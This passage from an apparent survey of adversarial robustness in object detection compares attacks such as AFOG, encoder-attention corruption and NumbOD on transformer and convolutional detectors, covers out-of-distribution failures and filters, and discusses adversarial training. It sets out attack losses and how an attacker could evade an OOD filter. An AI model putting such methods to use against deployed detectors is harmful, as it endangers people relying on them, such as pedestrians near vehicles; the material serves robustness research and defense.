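By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight in the map, before any clipping, is the image gradient at that pixel times the current perturbation there. If the perturbation has raised a pixel value by 0.02, for example, the weight grows when raising that value increases the detector's error and shrinks when raising it reduces the error. Shrinking the weight weakens a change that was working against the attack. The perturbation follows the sign of the image gradient, as in TOG, as long as the weight stays positive.

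The projection keeps each pixel's change within the budget of 0.031, or 8 levels, whatever weight the map gives it. A weight of 1.5 turns a change of 0.02 into 0.03, but a weight of 2 would turn it into 0.04, which the projection cuts back to 0.031. Even with the map, AFOG changes 97 percent of the pixels on DETR with ResNet-50, by an average of 0.017, or a little over 4 levels.

AFOG takes ten steps. Its two variants change only the list of objects that the loss treats as true. AFOG-V uses an empty list, which pushes the detector toward predicting no objects, much like TOG's vanishing attack. To fabricate objects, AFOG-F keeps all of the detector's predictions, including those below the usual confidence threshold of 0.5, and moves their scores toward 1.

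### Results on twelve transformers

Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detectors on 5,000 COCO images. An asterisk marks a detector built in the DINO framework with the named backbone.

| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50* | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
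| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet* | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt* | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Swin-L* | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| InternImage* | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| FocalNet* | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| EVA* | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The paper's headline claim is that AFOG reduces mAP by a factor of up to 37.79. That figure comes from AFOG-F on AlignDETR, where mAP falls from 51.4 to 1.36. Plain AFOG reduces mAP by factors of about 2.5 (DETA) to 14 (ViTDet). The largest factor in the table is actually about 61, from AFOG-V on ViTDet, where mAP falls from 54.9 to 0.9. These ratios are unstable when the final score is close to zero. Measured in points, the AlignDETR and ViTDet drops are much closer, at about 50 and 54.

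The choice of attack loss matters more than the choice of detector. AFOG-V and AFOG-F reduce both DETA and AlignDETR to less than 5 mAP, although both appear fairly robust under plain AFOG. In a test with plain AFOG alone, DETA would appear to be the most robust of the twelve detectors, keeping 41 percent of its accuracy.

Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG with and without the attention map and found that the map improved the attack by 15.1 percent on average. The largest gain was 30.6 percent, on InternImage. These are percentages of the adversarial mAP, which is already small. AFOG lowers InternImage's mAP from 56.9 to 7.3, and without the map the score would be about 10. Ordinary gradient steps therefore cause most of the drop, and the map accounts for a few points of it.

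### AFOG against earlier attacks

AFOG's comparison with about ten earlier attacks on transformers is much less informative than it looks. Yahn and colleagues took the other attacks' scores from earlier papers, which used different budgets and numbers of steps. Several of those attacks also used perturbations computed on one detector and transferred to another, whereas AFOG used the victim's gradients. For example, the claimed 82.7 percent improvement on Swin compares the detector's score of 7.3 under AFOG with 42.3 under GHFD, a transferred attack. Most of that gap could come from access to the victim's weights.

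TOG doesn't appear in the transformer comparison. Yahn and colleagues compared it with AFOG only on three convolutional detectors, using the results Chow and colleagues published in 2020 and the same 8-level limit.

| Detector (VOC) | Clean mAP | TOG | AFOG | SSIM, TOG | SSIM, AFOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 2.28 | 0.875 | 0.801 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
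| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 0.862 | 0.788 |

Neither attack is clearly stronger. The paper's text gives slightly different AFOG scores for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN (2.62 and 2.07), but the order stays the same. Yahn and colleagues describe AFOG as less visible than other attacks. Its L2 distances are smaller than TOG's, but its SSIM is also lower on all three detectors, which suggests its changes are more visible.

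No one seems to have published a test of TOG on transformers. The closest substitute is AFOG without its map. Like untargeted TOG, it takes ten signed steps that raise the detector's full loss, but it starts from random noise. If these two attacks are roughly equivalent, TOG would come within a few points of full AFOG on most of these detectors.

### Attacking the encoder's attention directly

AFOG disrupts the detector's own attention without targeting it. Yahn and colleagues plotted the encoder's attention weights for a point on an elephant. The weights outlined the whole animal at first, but the outline had disappeared by the eighth step of the attack. In two photographs where the attack failed, the encoder's attention kept its structure and the detector still found the main object.

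Jayasundara and colleagues made this side effect the goal. Their attack tries to change the logits in the encoder's last layer. It first runs the detector on the clean image and collects the set O of tokens that lie inside any box with a confidence above 0.5. It then computes a corrupted set of logits z* for those tokens and minimizes the squared distance to them:

$$L = \frac{1}{n_h\,|O|}\sum_{m=1}^{n_h}\sum_{t\in O}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(z^{(m)}_{ts}(x') - z^{*(m)}_{ts}\right)^2$$

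Here n_h is the number of heads and S is the number of tokens. The targets z* stay fixed while the image changes. For deformable attention, the few sampled locations replace the S tokens, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

Jayasundara and colleagues tried four ways to corrupt the logits. Dispersion sets them all to zero, so every token gets the same weight. Re-ranking reverses their order, and permutation shuffles them. Peak-suppression gives the highest logit to the token that had the lowest and flattens the rest. The third column of the table shows the result of each method for an invented example of four tokens with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0.

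| Target | mAP, DETR with ResNet-50 | Weights in the invented case | mAP, DINO with Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 42.1 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 56.8 |
| None (random noise) | 39.9 | – | 56.2 |
| Dispersion | 0.97 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | 1.28 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 | 1.44 |
| Peak-suppression | 2.48 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 | 1.59 |
| Permutation | 2.58 | 0.04, 0.83, 0.02, 0.11 | 9.22 |

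Dispersion lowers the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 to 0.97, compared with 4.1 for plain AFOG with the same budget and number of steps. Jayasundara and colleagues report that their attack beats AFOG even when it uses a quarter of the budget or half the steps.

The attack targets the logits rather than the weights that softmax produces from them, because softmax weakens gradients. When the attack targeted the weights instead, dispersion left an mAP of 7.96 and re-ranking left 7.45. DAG uses raw class scores for the same reason.

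The result on DINO with Swin-L is less impressive than it first appears. Jayasundara and colleagues compare their remaining mAP of 1.44 with 7.3 for "the strongest prior attack", meaning plain AFOG, but AFOG-V had already lowered the same detector to 2.4. They also chose re-ranking as the target after trying all four. When they fixed the target as dispersion, their attack left between 3.98 and 11.56 mAP on six DINO-based detectors with different backbones. AFOG-V left between 1.5 and 4.1 on those six and was stronger on every one. The encoder attack clearly leads on the two original DETR models, where attention covers the whole image, but with deformable attention its lead depends on picking the right target.

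### Whether attention is the weak point

Jayasundara and colleagues argue that, because attacks on four different targets all work, the weakness must lie in the attention itself. The results across layers give this some support. Attacking only the last encoder layer, which feeds the decoder, leaves DETR at 0.97. Attacking any one of the first five leaves it between 2.57 and 7.36, and attacking all six together is no more effective than attacking the last alone.

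Another possible explanation is that the decoder fails because the values are wrong, not because the encoder combines them in the wrong proportions. A perturbation can only change the logits in the last layer by changing the output of the backbone and the earlier layers, and this also changes the values, because the encoder computes both from the same tokens. Feature attacks such as UEA's damage detectors that have no attention layers, so corrupted features alone can be enough.

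One could test whether the attack depends on changes in attention by running the attacked image through the network with the clean image's attention weights. If the detections returned, the changed attention weights would be the cause, and otherwise the changed features would be. Jayasundara and colleagues don't report this test or compare their loss with a feature loss at the same budget.

### NumbOD works from the final boxes

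In *NumbOD*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that uses only boxes and class scores, because all detectors output these regardless of architecture. They call the attack "model-agnostic", but it still needs the victim model's gradients, so the term means that the same method works on many architectures, not that a single perturbation does.

For each real object, NumbOD attacks the position of the k boxes with the highest IoU, and the class of the k boxes with the highest IoU among those with the right label. Like DAG's rule for positive proposals, this selection relies on human annotations.

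The position loss pulls the top-left and bottom-right corners of each box toward (0, 0), so the box shrinks into a corner of the image. The class loss lowers the true class's score and raises the background score.

A third part of the loss deals with spatial frequency. NumbOD uses a wavelet transform to split the image into a smooth, low-frequency part and a finely detailed, high-frequency part. The loss falls when the attack changes the detailed part and rises when it changes the smooth part:

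$$J_{freq} = d\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big) - d\big(\psi(x),\psi(x')\big)$$

In this formula, φ keeps only the low frequencies, ψ keeps only the high ones, and d measures the difference between two images. With the simplest wavelet, the smooth part of a two-by-two block of pixels is proportional to the sum of its values, and the detailed part is proportional to the sum of one diagonal minus the sum of the other. Brightening all four pixels by 8 levels changes only the smooth part, while adding 8 to one diagonal and subtracting 8 from the other changes only the detailed part. The loss therefore favors a fine checkerboard over an even change in brightness. Zhou and colleagues expect such fine patterns to do more damage because neural networks depend heavily on texture.

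With a perturbation limit of 8 levels and 50 rounds per image, NumbOD lowered Deformable DETR's mAP at IoU 0.5 from 60.79 to 1.69 on COCO and from 78.51 to 3.22 on VOC. On COCO, the detector's mAP at the stricter IoU of 0.75 was still 1.32, so most of the boxes that survived were still in the right place. Faster R-CNN scored 0.38 at IoU 0.5 and 0.06 at 0.75, which suggests that many of its surviving boxes had shifted.

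Zhou and colleagues write that TOG can't attack newer detectors that lack an RPN or anchors. That seems too strong, since AFOG-V does nearly the same thing as TOG's vanishing attack and works on all twelve transformers. Zhou and colleagues compared NumbOD with TOG only on two convolutional detectors, Faster R-CNN and VFNet. On COCO, TOG reduced mAP at IoU 0.5 to 8.90 on Faster R-CNN and 12.85 on VFNet, while NumbOD reduced it to 0.38 and 5.49. They don't say how many steps TOG took.

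### Are transformers harder to attack?

Transformer detectors don't appear to be more robust than convolutional ones when the attacker has access to the weights. NumbOD offers the fairest comparison because it used the same attack, budget and images for every detector. On COCO, Deformable DETR kept 2.8 percent of its clean mAP, ranking fifth of the nine detectors tested. Among the convolutional detectors, Faster R-CNN kept 0.7 percent and the one-stage VFNet kept 10.7 percent. Size doesn't help much either. EVA has over a billion parameters, and AFOG-V still reduces its mAP from 62.1 to 4.1.

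It is less clear how well attacks transfer from convolutional detectors to transformers. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that they transfer poorly, based on a table of earlier results compiled by Yahn and colleagues. In that table, RAP, UEA and DAG reduce DETR's mAP to between 24.7 and 28.6 with a budget of 16 levels and 50 steps. GHFD reduces it to 12.7, and GARSDC reduces it to 6.0 after more than 3,000 steps. If the clean score was close to 42, even DAG removed about a third of it. DAG also transfers poorly between convolutional detectors, so these figures are weak evidence about transformers in particular.

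They also cite Nazeri and colleagues in support, but that study only tested the opposite direction, from DETR to Faster R-CNN. The ten-step attack made on DETR with ResNet-50 lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 54.8 percent as many points as it lowered DETR's. Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points, though Nazeri and colleagues call this limited transfer. On KITTI it lost about 26 points from a clean score of 55.3, or nearly half. The study also found that the one-step attack transferred best to Faster R-CNN, but this is partly because it measured transfer as a ratio. The one-step attack does little harm to DETR, and on COCO it lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only about 8.5 points.

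Other results for attacks transferred from convolutional models vary widely. According to *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), perturbations made on YOLOv8x succeeded 73.6 percent of the time against a Swin Transformer detector, compared with 80.4 percent against Faster R-CNN. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD images made on YOLOv3 did far more damage to DETR than to DINO with a Swin-L backbone. DETR and DINO are both detection transformers, so attention in the detector can't explain the difference.

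The Swin-L backbone might explain why DINO withstood the OSFD images made on YOLOv3. Jayasundara and colleagues transferred perturbations from DETR to DINO, both with ResNet-50 backbones, and DINO's mAP fell from 49.2 to 12.19. DINO's design evidently doesn't block transferred attacks by itself. But that test used a different attack and another transformer as the source, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Running the OSFD images from YOLOv3 on DINO with ResNet-50 would show whether Swin-L protected it.

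## Inputs outside the training distribution

A detector can also fail on an image that nobody has tampered with. A detector trained only on the 20 VOC classes has no elephant class and may label an elephant as a cow, and one trained on clear photographs may miss a car in heavy snow. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) because they differ in kind from the training data.

A detector with no elephant class cannot label an elephant correctly, whereas it has the right label for a car seen from an unusual angle but fails to give it. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, call objects like the elephant "unknown unknowns" and unusual views of familiar objects "unknown knowns". They distinguish both from background such as grass and sky, which a detector sees in training and learns to ignore. Their paper was the first to set out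 formally how to test detectors on objects outside their training classes, a problem researchers now call open-set detection.

### How an unfamiliar object gets a familiar name

Faster R-CNN and SSD divide a total probability of 1 among the known classes and "background". Suppose a region gets raw scores of 5 for "cow", 3 for "horse" and 2 for "background", and the other classes are negligible. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. An elephant that matches every class less well might get scores of 2, 0 and −1. Its probabilities would be exactly the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities therefore can't show that the animal is a little like a cow and not much like anything.

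The detector should classify the elephant as background, but it learned that class from regions without objects, and an elephant looks more like a cow than like grass. Dhamija and colleagues argue that no dataset could include examples of every other object in the world. They also point out that a high background probability does not rule out a detection when researchers evaluate these detectors. The evaluation uses each class probability separately, because the background probability can exceed that of the correct class even for a familiar object. A region with 0.6 for "background" and 0.3 for "cow" can therefore count as a cow with a confidence of 0.3.

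RetinaNet scores each class independently, so it could give an elephant a low score for every class if it was never trained on elephants. But it only learns a boundary between cows and the other things in its training images, and it classifies anything on the cow side as a cow, however different it is from the cows in the training data. YOLO has an objectness score, which its designers describe as the probability that a box contains a known object. This score should reject unfamiliar objects earlier, but Dhamija and colleagues found that it is also high for many of them.

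The wrong label an object gets seems to depend on which known class it resembles. In photographs of elephants, clocks and tools, none of which are VOC classes, a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC detected a cow with confidence 0.96 and a horse with confidence 0.93. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives examples of detectors labeling a goat "cow" and a giraffe "cow", "sheep", "dog" or "horse".

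The detector's early layers may well register that a giraffe isn't a horse. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, took the features inside each detected box and measured their distance from the average features of the known classes. They then checked how well this distance separates familiar from unfamiliar objects. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar detection looks more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. These are the results for detectors trained on VOC:

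| Where the features come from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, last stage of the backbone | 93.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, feature pyramid (combines backbone features at several scales) | 82.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, first fully connected layer of the second stage | 60.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, second fully connected layer | 65.0 |
| Deformable DETR, backbone | 92.9 |
| Deformable DETR, decoder | 48.8 |

The backbone separates the two groups well, but the later layers, which only locate and classify objects from the known classes, mostly don't. Lee and colleagues explain that training doesn't encourage those layers to preserve the information that distinguishes unknown objects. However, a low AUROC doesn't prove that the later layers have discarded this information, because a distance measure can miss differences that lie in only a few directions. The contrast is also much weaker for detectors trained on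 BDD100K, a driving dataset, where Deformable DETR's decoder reaches an AUROC of 87.6.

### How unfamiliar conditions hide familiar objects

Snow removes or distorts the edges and textures that a detector's backbone has learned to detect. As a simplified example, suppose the objectness logit is the amount of visual evidence minus 3. A car in a clear photograph provides 6 units of evidence, which gives a logit of 3 and a score of 0.95. If snow hides half the evidence, the score drops to 0.5, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 misses the car. If snow hides two thirds of it, the score drops to 0.27.

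Unfamiliar conditions can also cause wrong labels and false boxes. Dhamija and colleagues show one example in which rain or snow leads a detector to label a known object "bottle" with 0.95 confidence, and another in which it detects a train with 0.86 confidence where there is only background.

*COCO-O* (2023) measures the effect on pictures of familiar objects in six unfamiliar styles. According to *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024), the benchmark has 6,782 images collected online. The table gives the mAP of two detectors with standard ImageNet-pretrained backbones and lists the styles from most to least detailed. "Handmade" means objects such as craft models.

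| Detector | COCO | Weather | Painting | Handmade | Cartoon | Tattoo | Sketch | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 25.1 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 16.4 |
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 25.9 | 23.7 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 16.6 |

Faster R-CNN's mAP falls by a third in bad weather and by three quarters on sketches. For both detectors, the less detail a set's pictures have, the lower the score, which fits the idea that the backbone is missing the textures it relies on. But the six sets show different scenes, so this isn't proof, and the tattoos might be harder for some other reason, such as odd poses or curved skin.

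*COCO-O* also reports an "effective robustness" for each detector, which helps separate robustness from general accuracy. The published values match the mean score on the six styles minus 45 percent of the COCO score, so a detector with an effective robustness of zero loses 55 percent of its mAP. Pretraining the whole Faster R-CNN on another detection dataset, Objects365, raises its mean on the six styles from 16.4 to 19.3, but it also raises its COCO score to 42.1, so its effective robustness is only 0.32. Pretraining the backbone on a larger version of ImageNet gives a slightly lower mean of 18.7 but a higher effective robustness of 1.20. None of the twelve versions of the two detectors in this comparison keeps half of its COCO score. Both designs are old, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current detection transformer would perform.

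Other benchmarks alter existing photographs, which avoids comparing different scenes. COCO-C adds artificial damage such as blur and noise. COCO-DC changes only the background, such as its color or texture, in 1,127 COCO images where the object stands out clearly. Nguyen and colleagues measured only small drops in performance with random noise, which suggests that mild damage does far less harm than a change of style.

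### What reaches mAP

When a detector misses or mislabels familiar objects, mAP falls just as it does under an attack. But if fog lowers the confidence of every box equally, mAP stays the same even when the boxes drop below the user's confidence threshold, so benchmarks such as COCO-O may understate how many objects a deployed detector misses.

Unfamiliar objects affect mAP much less. If elephants aren't an annotated class, ignoring an elephant doesn't change the score, but labeling it a cow counts as a false positive for "cow". *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) calls this mislabeling an open-set error and notes that such errors lower mAP only on test images that include unknown objects.

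Adding objects from unknown classes to a test set can have little effect on mean average precision (mAP). Suppose a test set has 200 cows, and the detector finds all of them without a false alarm. Someone adds 50 photographs with one elephant each, and the detector labels every elephant "cow" with more confidence than any real cow. The average precision (AP) for "cow" falls from 1 to 200/250, or 0.8. If the detector has 20 classes, mAP falls by only one point. If the elephants rank below the cows, mAP doesn't fall.

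A drop in precision also doesn't show whether open-set errors caused it. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that badly placed boxes, duplicate boxes and confusion between known classes also produce false positives. The paper tests models that search for whatever classes the user names. To isolate open-set errors, it names only classes that aren't labeled in the image, so every box the model outputs must be an open-set error.

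Researchers have proposed separate measures for fixed-class detectors. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) reported open-set error, ideally zero, beside precision and recall. Later papers count the unknown objects that get a known label, so the result depends on how many unknown objects the test set has. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues divide that count by the number of labeled unknown objects and also report unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the system finds and flags as unknown.

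### Flagging unfamiliar objects after detection

Much of the recent work gives each box a second score that estimates whether the object belongs to a known class. Most of this work uses the benchmark that came with VOS, a 2022 method that retrains the detector with artificial outliers. The detector trains on VOC or BDD100K and then runs on selected COCO and OpenImages photographs that are supposed to contain none of its classes, so the benchmark counts every box in them as unfamiliar.

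The usual measure besides AUROC is FPR95. Researchers set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar detections pass, and FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar ones that also pass, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues report the following values. PLUM is their own method, and SAFE trains a small network on selected backbone layers without changing the detector.

| Score | VOC detector, COCO images | VOC detector, OpenImages | BDD100K detector, COCO images | BDD100K detector, OpenImages |
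|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's class confidence | 72.04 | 74.57 | 80.77 | 79.04 |
| VOS | 46.35 | 54.44 | 45.88 | 37.00 |
| SAFE | 51.07 | 24.04 | 23.85 | 13.95 |
| PLUM | 44.16 | 29.25 | 24.35 | 13.87 |

Class confidence is a poor warning sign, since 72 percent or more of the unfamiliar objects pass. PLUM needs no training. It measures the distance at the last backbone stage, where z is the feature vector of the box scaled to unit length, μ is the average for a known class c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary around those averages:

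$$d = \min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

PLUM then adjusts for box size, because the typical distance changes with it. It ranks each box only against familiar boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. With one ranking for all boxes, the VOC detector's AUROC drops from 93.0 to 74.2. In one example, the detector calls a giraffe a horse with 0.96 confidence, and PLUM ranks the box below nearly all familiar boxes, at 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it fails to flag a zebra that looks like a horse.

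The benchmark has serious problems, and three re-examinations suggest that its scores are misleading. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that up to 13 percent of the supposedly unfamiliar objects belong to known classes, such as cars in the test images for a driving detector. In a set where 13 percent are mislabeled this way, a perfect filter that rejects every unknown object and passes 95 percent of the familiar ones would get an FPR95 of about 12. Some of the best scores in the table are not far above that. The images used to set the threshold have the opposite flaw, since some contain unlabeled camels and penguins. Correctly rejecting a camel there counts as an error, which makes the threshold more lenient.

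Montoya and colleagues also found people and dining tables in the images for the VOC detector. Their more damaging finding is that the second score applies only to boxes, so objects that never get a box can't count against it. Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K outputs no box on 59 percent of the OpenImages photographs, so AUROC and FPR95 on that set cover only the other 41 percent.

Lee and colleagues cite another analysis, in which most of VOS's advantage disappears when the familiar and unfamiliar objects both come from COCO. The filter may partly be learning to tell datasets apart. They tested PLUM for this by scoring boxes that contain no object, which should give an AUROC of 50. The result was within 6 points of 50 on three of the four pairings, but it was 73.5 for the VOC detector on OpenImages, so PLUM's 94.50 AUROC on that pairing probably partly reflects how the photographs look.

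Montoya and colleagues built a cleaned benchmark of 7,767 images to test Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and the detection transformer RT-DETR with a range of existing filters for flagging unknown objects. They divided the unknown objects for VOC detectors into "near" ones, such as foxes and zebras, and "far" ones. They called the unknown objects for BDD100K detectors "farther". On average, the systems correctly flagged about 14 percent of the near objects. They flagged about 3 percent of the farther objects with filters that use the detector's outputs and 9 percent with filters that use its internal features. AUROC and FPR95 scores differed little between near and far objects.

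A detector tends to misclassify an unfamiliar object that resembles a known class and to ignore one that doesn't. The comparison with the "farther" objects is less certain than the one between "near" and "far" objects, because it also involves a different detector, trained on different data. If an unknown object in an image is unlabeled, correctly flagging it can be counted as an error.

Wu and colleagues fine-tune the detector itself on images that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, training it to treat their contents as background. False detections on unfamiliar objects fell by 82 to 91 percent for detectors trained on BDD100K and by 72 to 86 percent for those trained on VOC. But the detector then ignores objects it would have misnamed, so a car that might have braked for a camel it mistook for a horse may not brake at all.

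### Why adversarial and unfamiliar inputs share the name "deception"

Ling Liu's group, which developed TOG, treats adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs as one problem. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, call both "deception" and propose XEnsemble, a defense that checks inputs and outputs with several models. (This is Wenqi Wei, not the Wei who led the work on UEA.)

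Wei and Liu's case is mainly practical. Either kind of input can make a network give a confident wrong answer, and the network's operator doesn't know in advance which kind will arrive. Defenses built for one kind often fail on the other. Wei and Liu also compare a network to an ordinary program, which should check its input before using it. In one of their examples, an image classifier correctly labels 94.8 percent of the pictures from its own dataset but labels an apple "bird" and a cell phone "airplane".

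They also write that both problems arise because someone has "altered maliciously" the input to the model. That describes a person who deliberately submits the wrong kind of picture, and Wu and colleagues agree that an adversary can exploit unfamiliar objects this way. But unfamiliar inputs, such as snow or a camel on a road, can also occur without an adversary.

A gradient attack needs the target detector's weights, or a substitute detector similar enough for the perturbation to transfer. An attacker who uses an unfamiliar object instead only has to guess which classes the training data left out.

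Computing a perturbation often takes very little time. In tests on image classifiers, Wei and Liu measured about 0.02 seconds per image for a single gradient step, but up to 795 seconds for the slowest attack. An attacker can instead use an object unfamiliar to the detector, and the effort then depends on how hard such an object is to find.

Computing an adversarial perturbation takes more work than showing a detector an unfamiliar object, but it gives the attacker far more control. On ImageNet, three versions of one slow attack made a classifier give 94 to 100 percent of the images the label it had considered least likely. A detector that was never trained on giraffes, by contrast, labels a giraffe as whichever known class it resembles. An attacker could try many objects until one produced the desired label. But TOG can also reliably make a detector miss a pedestrian, which no unfamiliar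 object placed beside the pedestrian would do.

A defense can try to recover the correct answer for an adversarial image, because the image has a clean original, but the best response to an unfamiliar object is to reject it, since there is no correct label to recover. Wei and Liu therefore measure repair for adversarial images and detection for out-of-distribution ones. A snow-covered car fits neither approach well, since rejecting it would mean discarding a real car.

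The case for joint treatment seems weaker for detectors than for the classifiers that Wei and Liu describe. A classifier must label every picture, so it always mislabels a picture from outside its classes. A detector can output nothing, which is correct for a picture of an apple if the user only cares about traffic.

### The fooling image

Inputs outside the training distribution can also be products of optimization. Xie and colleagues used DAG, an optimization method, to make an unrecognizable fooling image unlike any training photograph.

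DAG's example of an attack on a meaningless picture uses semantic segmentation, where the attacker can assign a target label to every pixel and so choose each false region's shape and class. The network divides the picture into areas of airplane, bus and background. DAG's detection version doesn't target background regions, so it can't create false objects in such a picture. TOG's fabrication attack could presumably start from a meaningless picture, though Chow and colleagues started from ordinary photographs.

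Xie and colleagues conclude that networks cover only a limited part of the space of possible features, and that both adversarial and fooling images fall in the unexplored parts. If so, an adversarial image could look ordinary to a person, with pixel changes of less than one brightness level, and still be out of distribution inside the network. It would have to differ from the training data in a specific way, since the perturbations from their DAG attack have almost no effect when shuffled.

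### Can an out-of-distribution filter catch an attack?

Wei and Liu describe an earlier proposal for image classifiers that flags both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples by their distance from the nearest known class. They judge its success on adversarial examples to be limited, and write that another out-of-distribution method, which adds noise to the input and rescales the output, fails "miserably".

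PLUM computes a similar distance for each box a detector predicts. Its benchmark contains ordinary photographs, so its scores don't show whether it would flag an attacked one. UEA pushes backbone features toward random values, which should put the resulting boxes far from every class average and make them fairly easy to flag. A mislabeling attack is probably harder to catch, especially if it moves the features of a dog close to those of a real cat.

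An attacker with the weights can also aim at the filter. The distance d is a smooth function of the image, so the attacker can add it to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}^{*} + \lambda\, d$$

Each step then lowers the attack loss and makes the box look more familiar, with λ setting the balance between the two. Making the box look familiar uses up part of the perturbation budget, but how much this protects the detector would have to be measured.

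A vanishing attack avoids the filter without being adapted to it, because PLUM, SAFE and VOS score the boxes that the detector outputs, and a successful attack leaves no box on the object. Detecting the attack would require testing the whole image or the regions that the detector rejected.

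## How much accuracy defended detectors keep

Nearly all the detectors in the attack experiments so far were undefended, and their scores fell to near zero. An owner can defend a detector by training it on attacked images (adversarial training) or by running several detectors and combining their boxes (fusion).

Either defense's score depends on whether the attacker takes the defense into account. An adaptive attack computes its gradients through the defended system, so each step works against both the defense and the detector. Reusing images made for the undefended detector only tests how well an old attack transfers to new weights, and a weak defense can score well on that test.

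### Which loss to train against

Ordinary training looks for weights W that give a low loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst image within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_{W}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,W)\right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack much like untargeted TOG, and the outer minimum is a normal training step on the attacked image. The weights change after every step, so each batch needs a new attack. With a ten-step attack, each training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) reduces this to about two by taking a single signed step from a random starting point, and claims that this works as well as the slower method.

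The attack used to train a detector can target the class loss, the box loss or both. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) found that attacking either loss makes both the labels and the boxes worse. This makes sense because both outputs depend on the same backbone features.

The same pixel change can still raise one loss and lower the other. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the class loss by 3 and lowers the box loss by 2. An attack on the sum of the losses brightens the pixel, which helps the detector place its boxes, while an attack on the box loss alone darkens it. Training only on the brightened version leaves the detector unprepared for the darkened one. According to the 2022 YOLO paper, a detector that becomes more robust in one task may become less robust in another.

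*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) avoids the conflict by computing an attack on each loss and training on only one of the two resulting images. A variant that handled clean images, class attacks and box attacks separately was the most robust to corrupted images but lowered accuracy on clean ones.

*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) keeps both losses but clips each one, because either could otherwise grow without limit and dominate the total. RAP's shape term, with its distant target, has the same problem. The method also balances the classes so the training attack affects all the objects in an image evenly. The YOLO paper adds the objectness loss, which earlier training methods left out even though it is the only part of YOLOv3's loss that covers every candidate box.

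Clean and attacked images also require conflicting changes to the weights during training. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), adversarial training kept the attack from completely fooling the detector, but labels and boxes became much less accurate, even on clean images. The conflict was worse for labels than for boxes. Since class scores also determine which boxes the detector keeps, errors in the labels can lead to errors in the boxes.

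That paper's own detector, RobustDet, uses a discriminator to tell clean images from attacked ones and adjusts its convolutions accordingly. Winter and colleagues cite later research suggesting that the discriminator helps mainly against strong perturbations. The discriminator also gives an adaptive attacker another component to target.

### Clean and attacked accuracy in the 2026 benchmark

Winter and colleagues also tested adversarial training, using the attacks from their transfer benchmark. They fine-tuned COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors on attacked versions of the VOC 2007 training images, then measured mAP at IoU 0.5 on the VOC 2007 test set. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are their strength settings. The OSFD test images were made by attacking the same type of detector as the one under test.

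| Detector and fine-tuning images | Clean | CAA, 30 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, no fine-tuning | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| YOLOv3, clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| YOLOv3, CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| YOLOv3, EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
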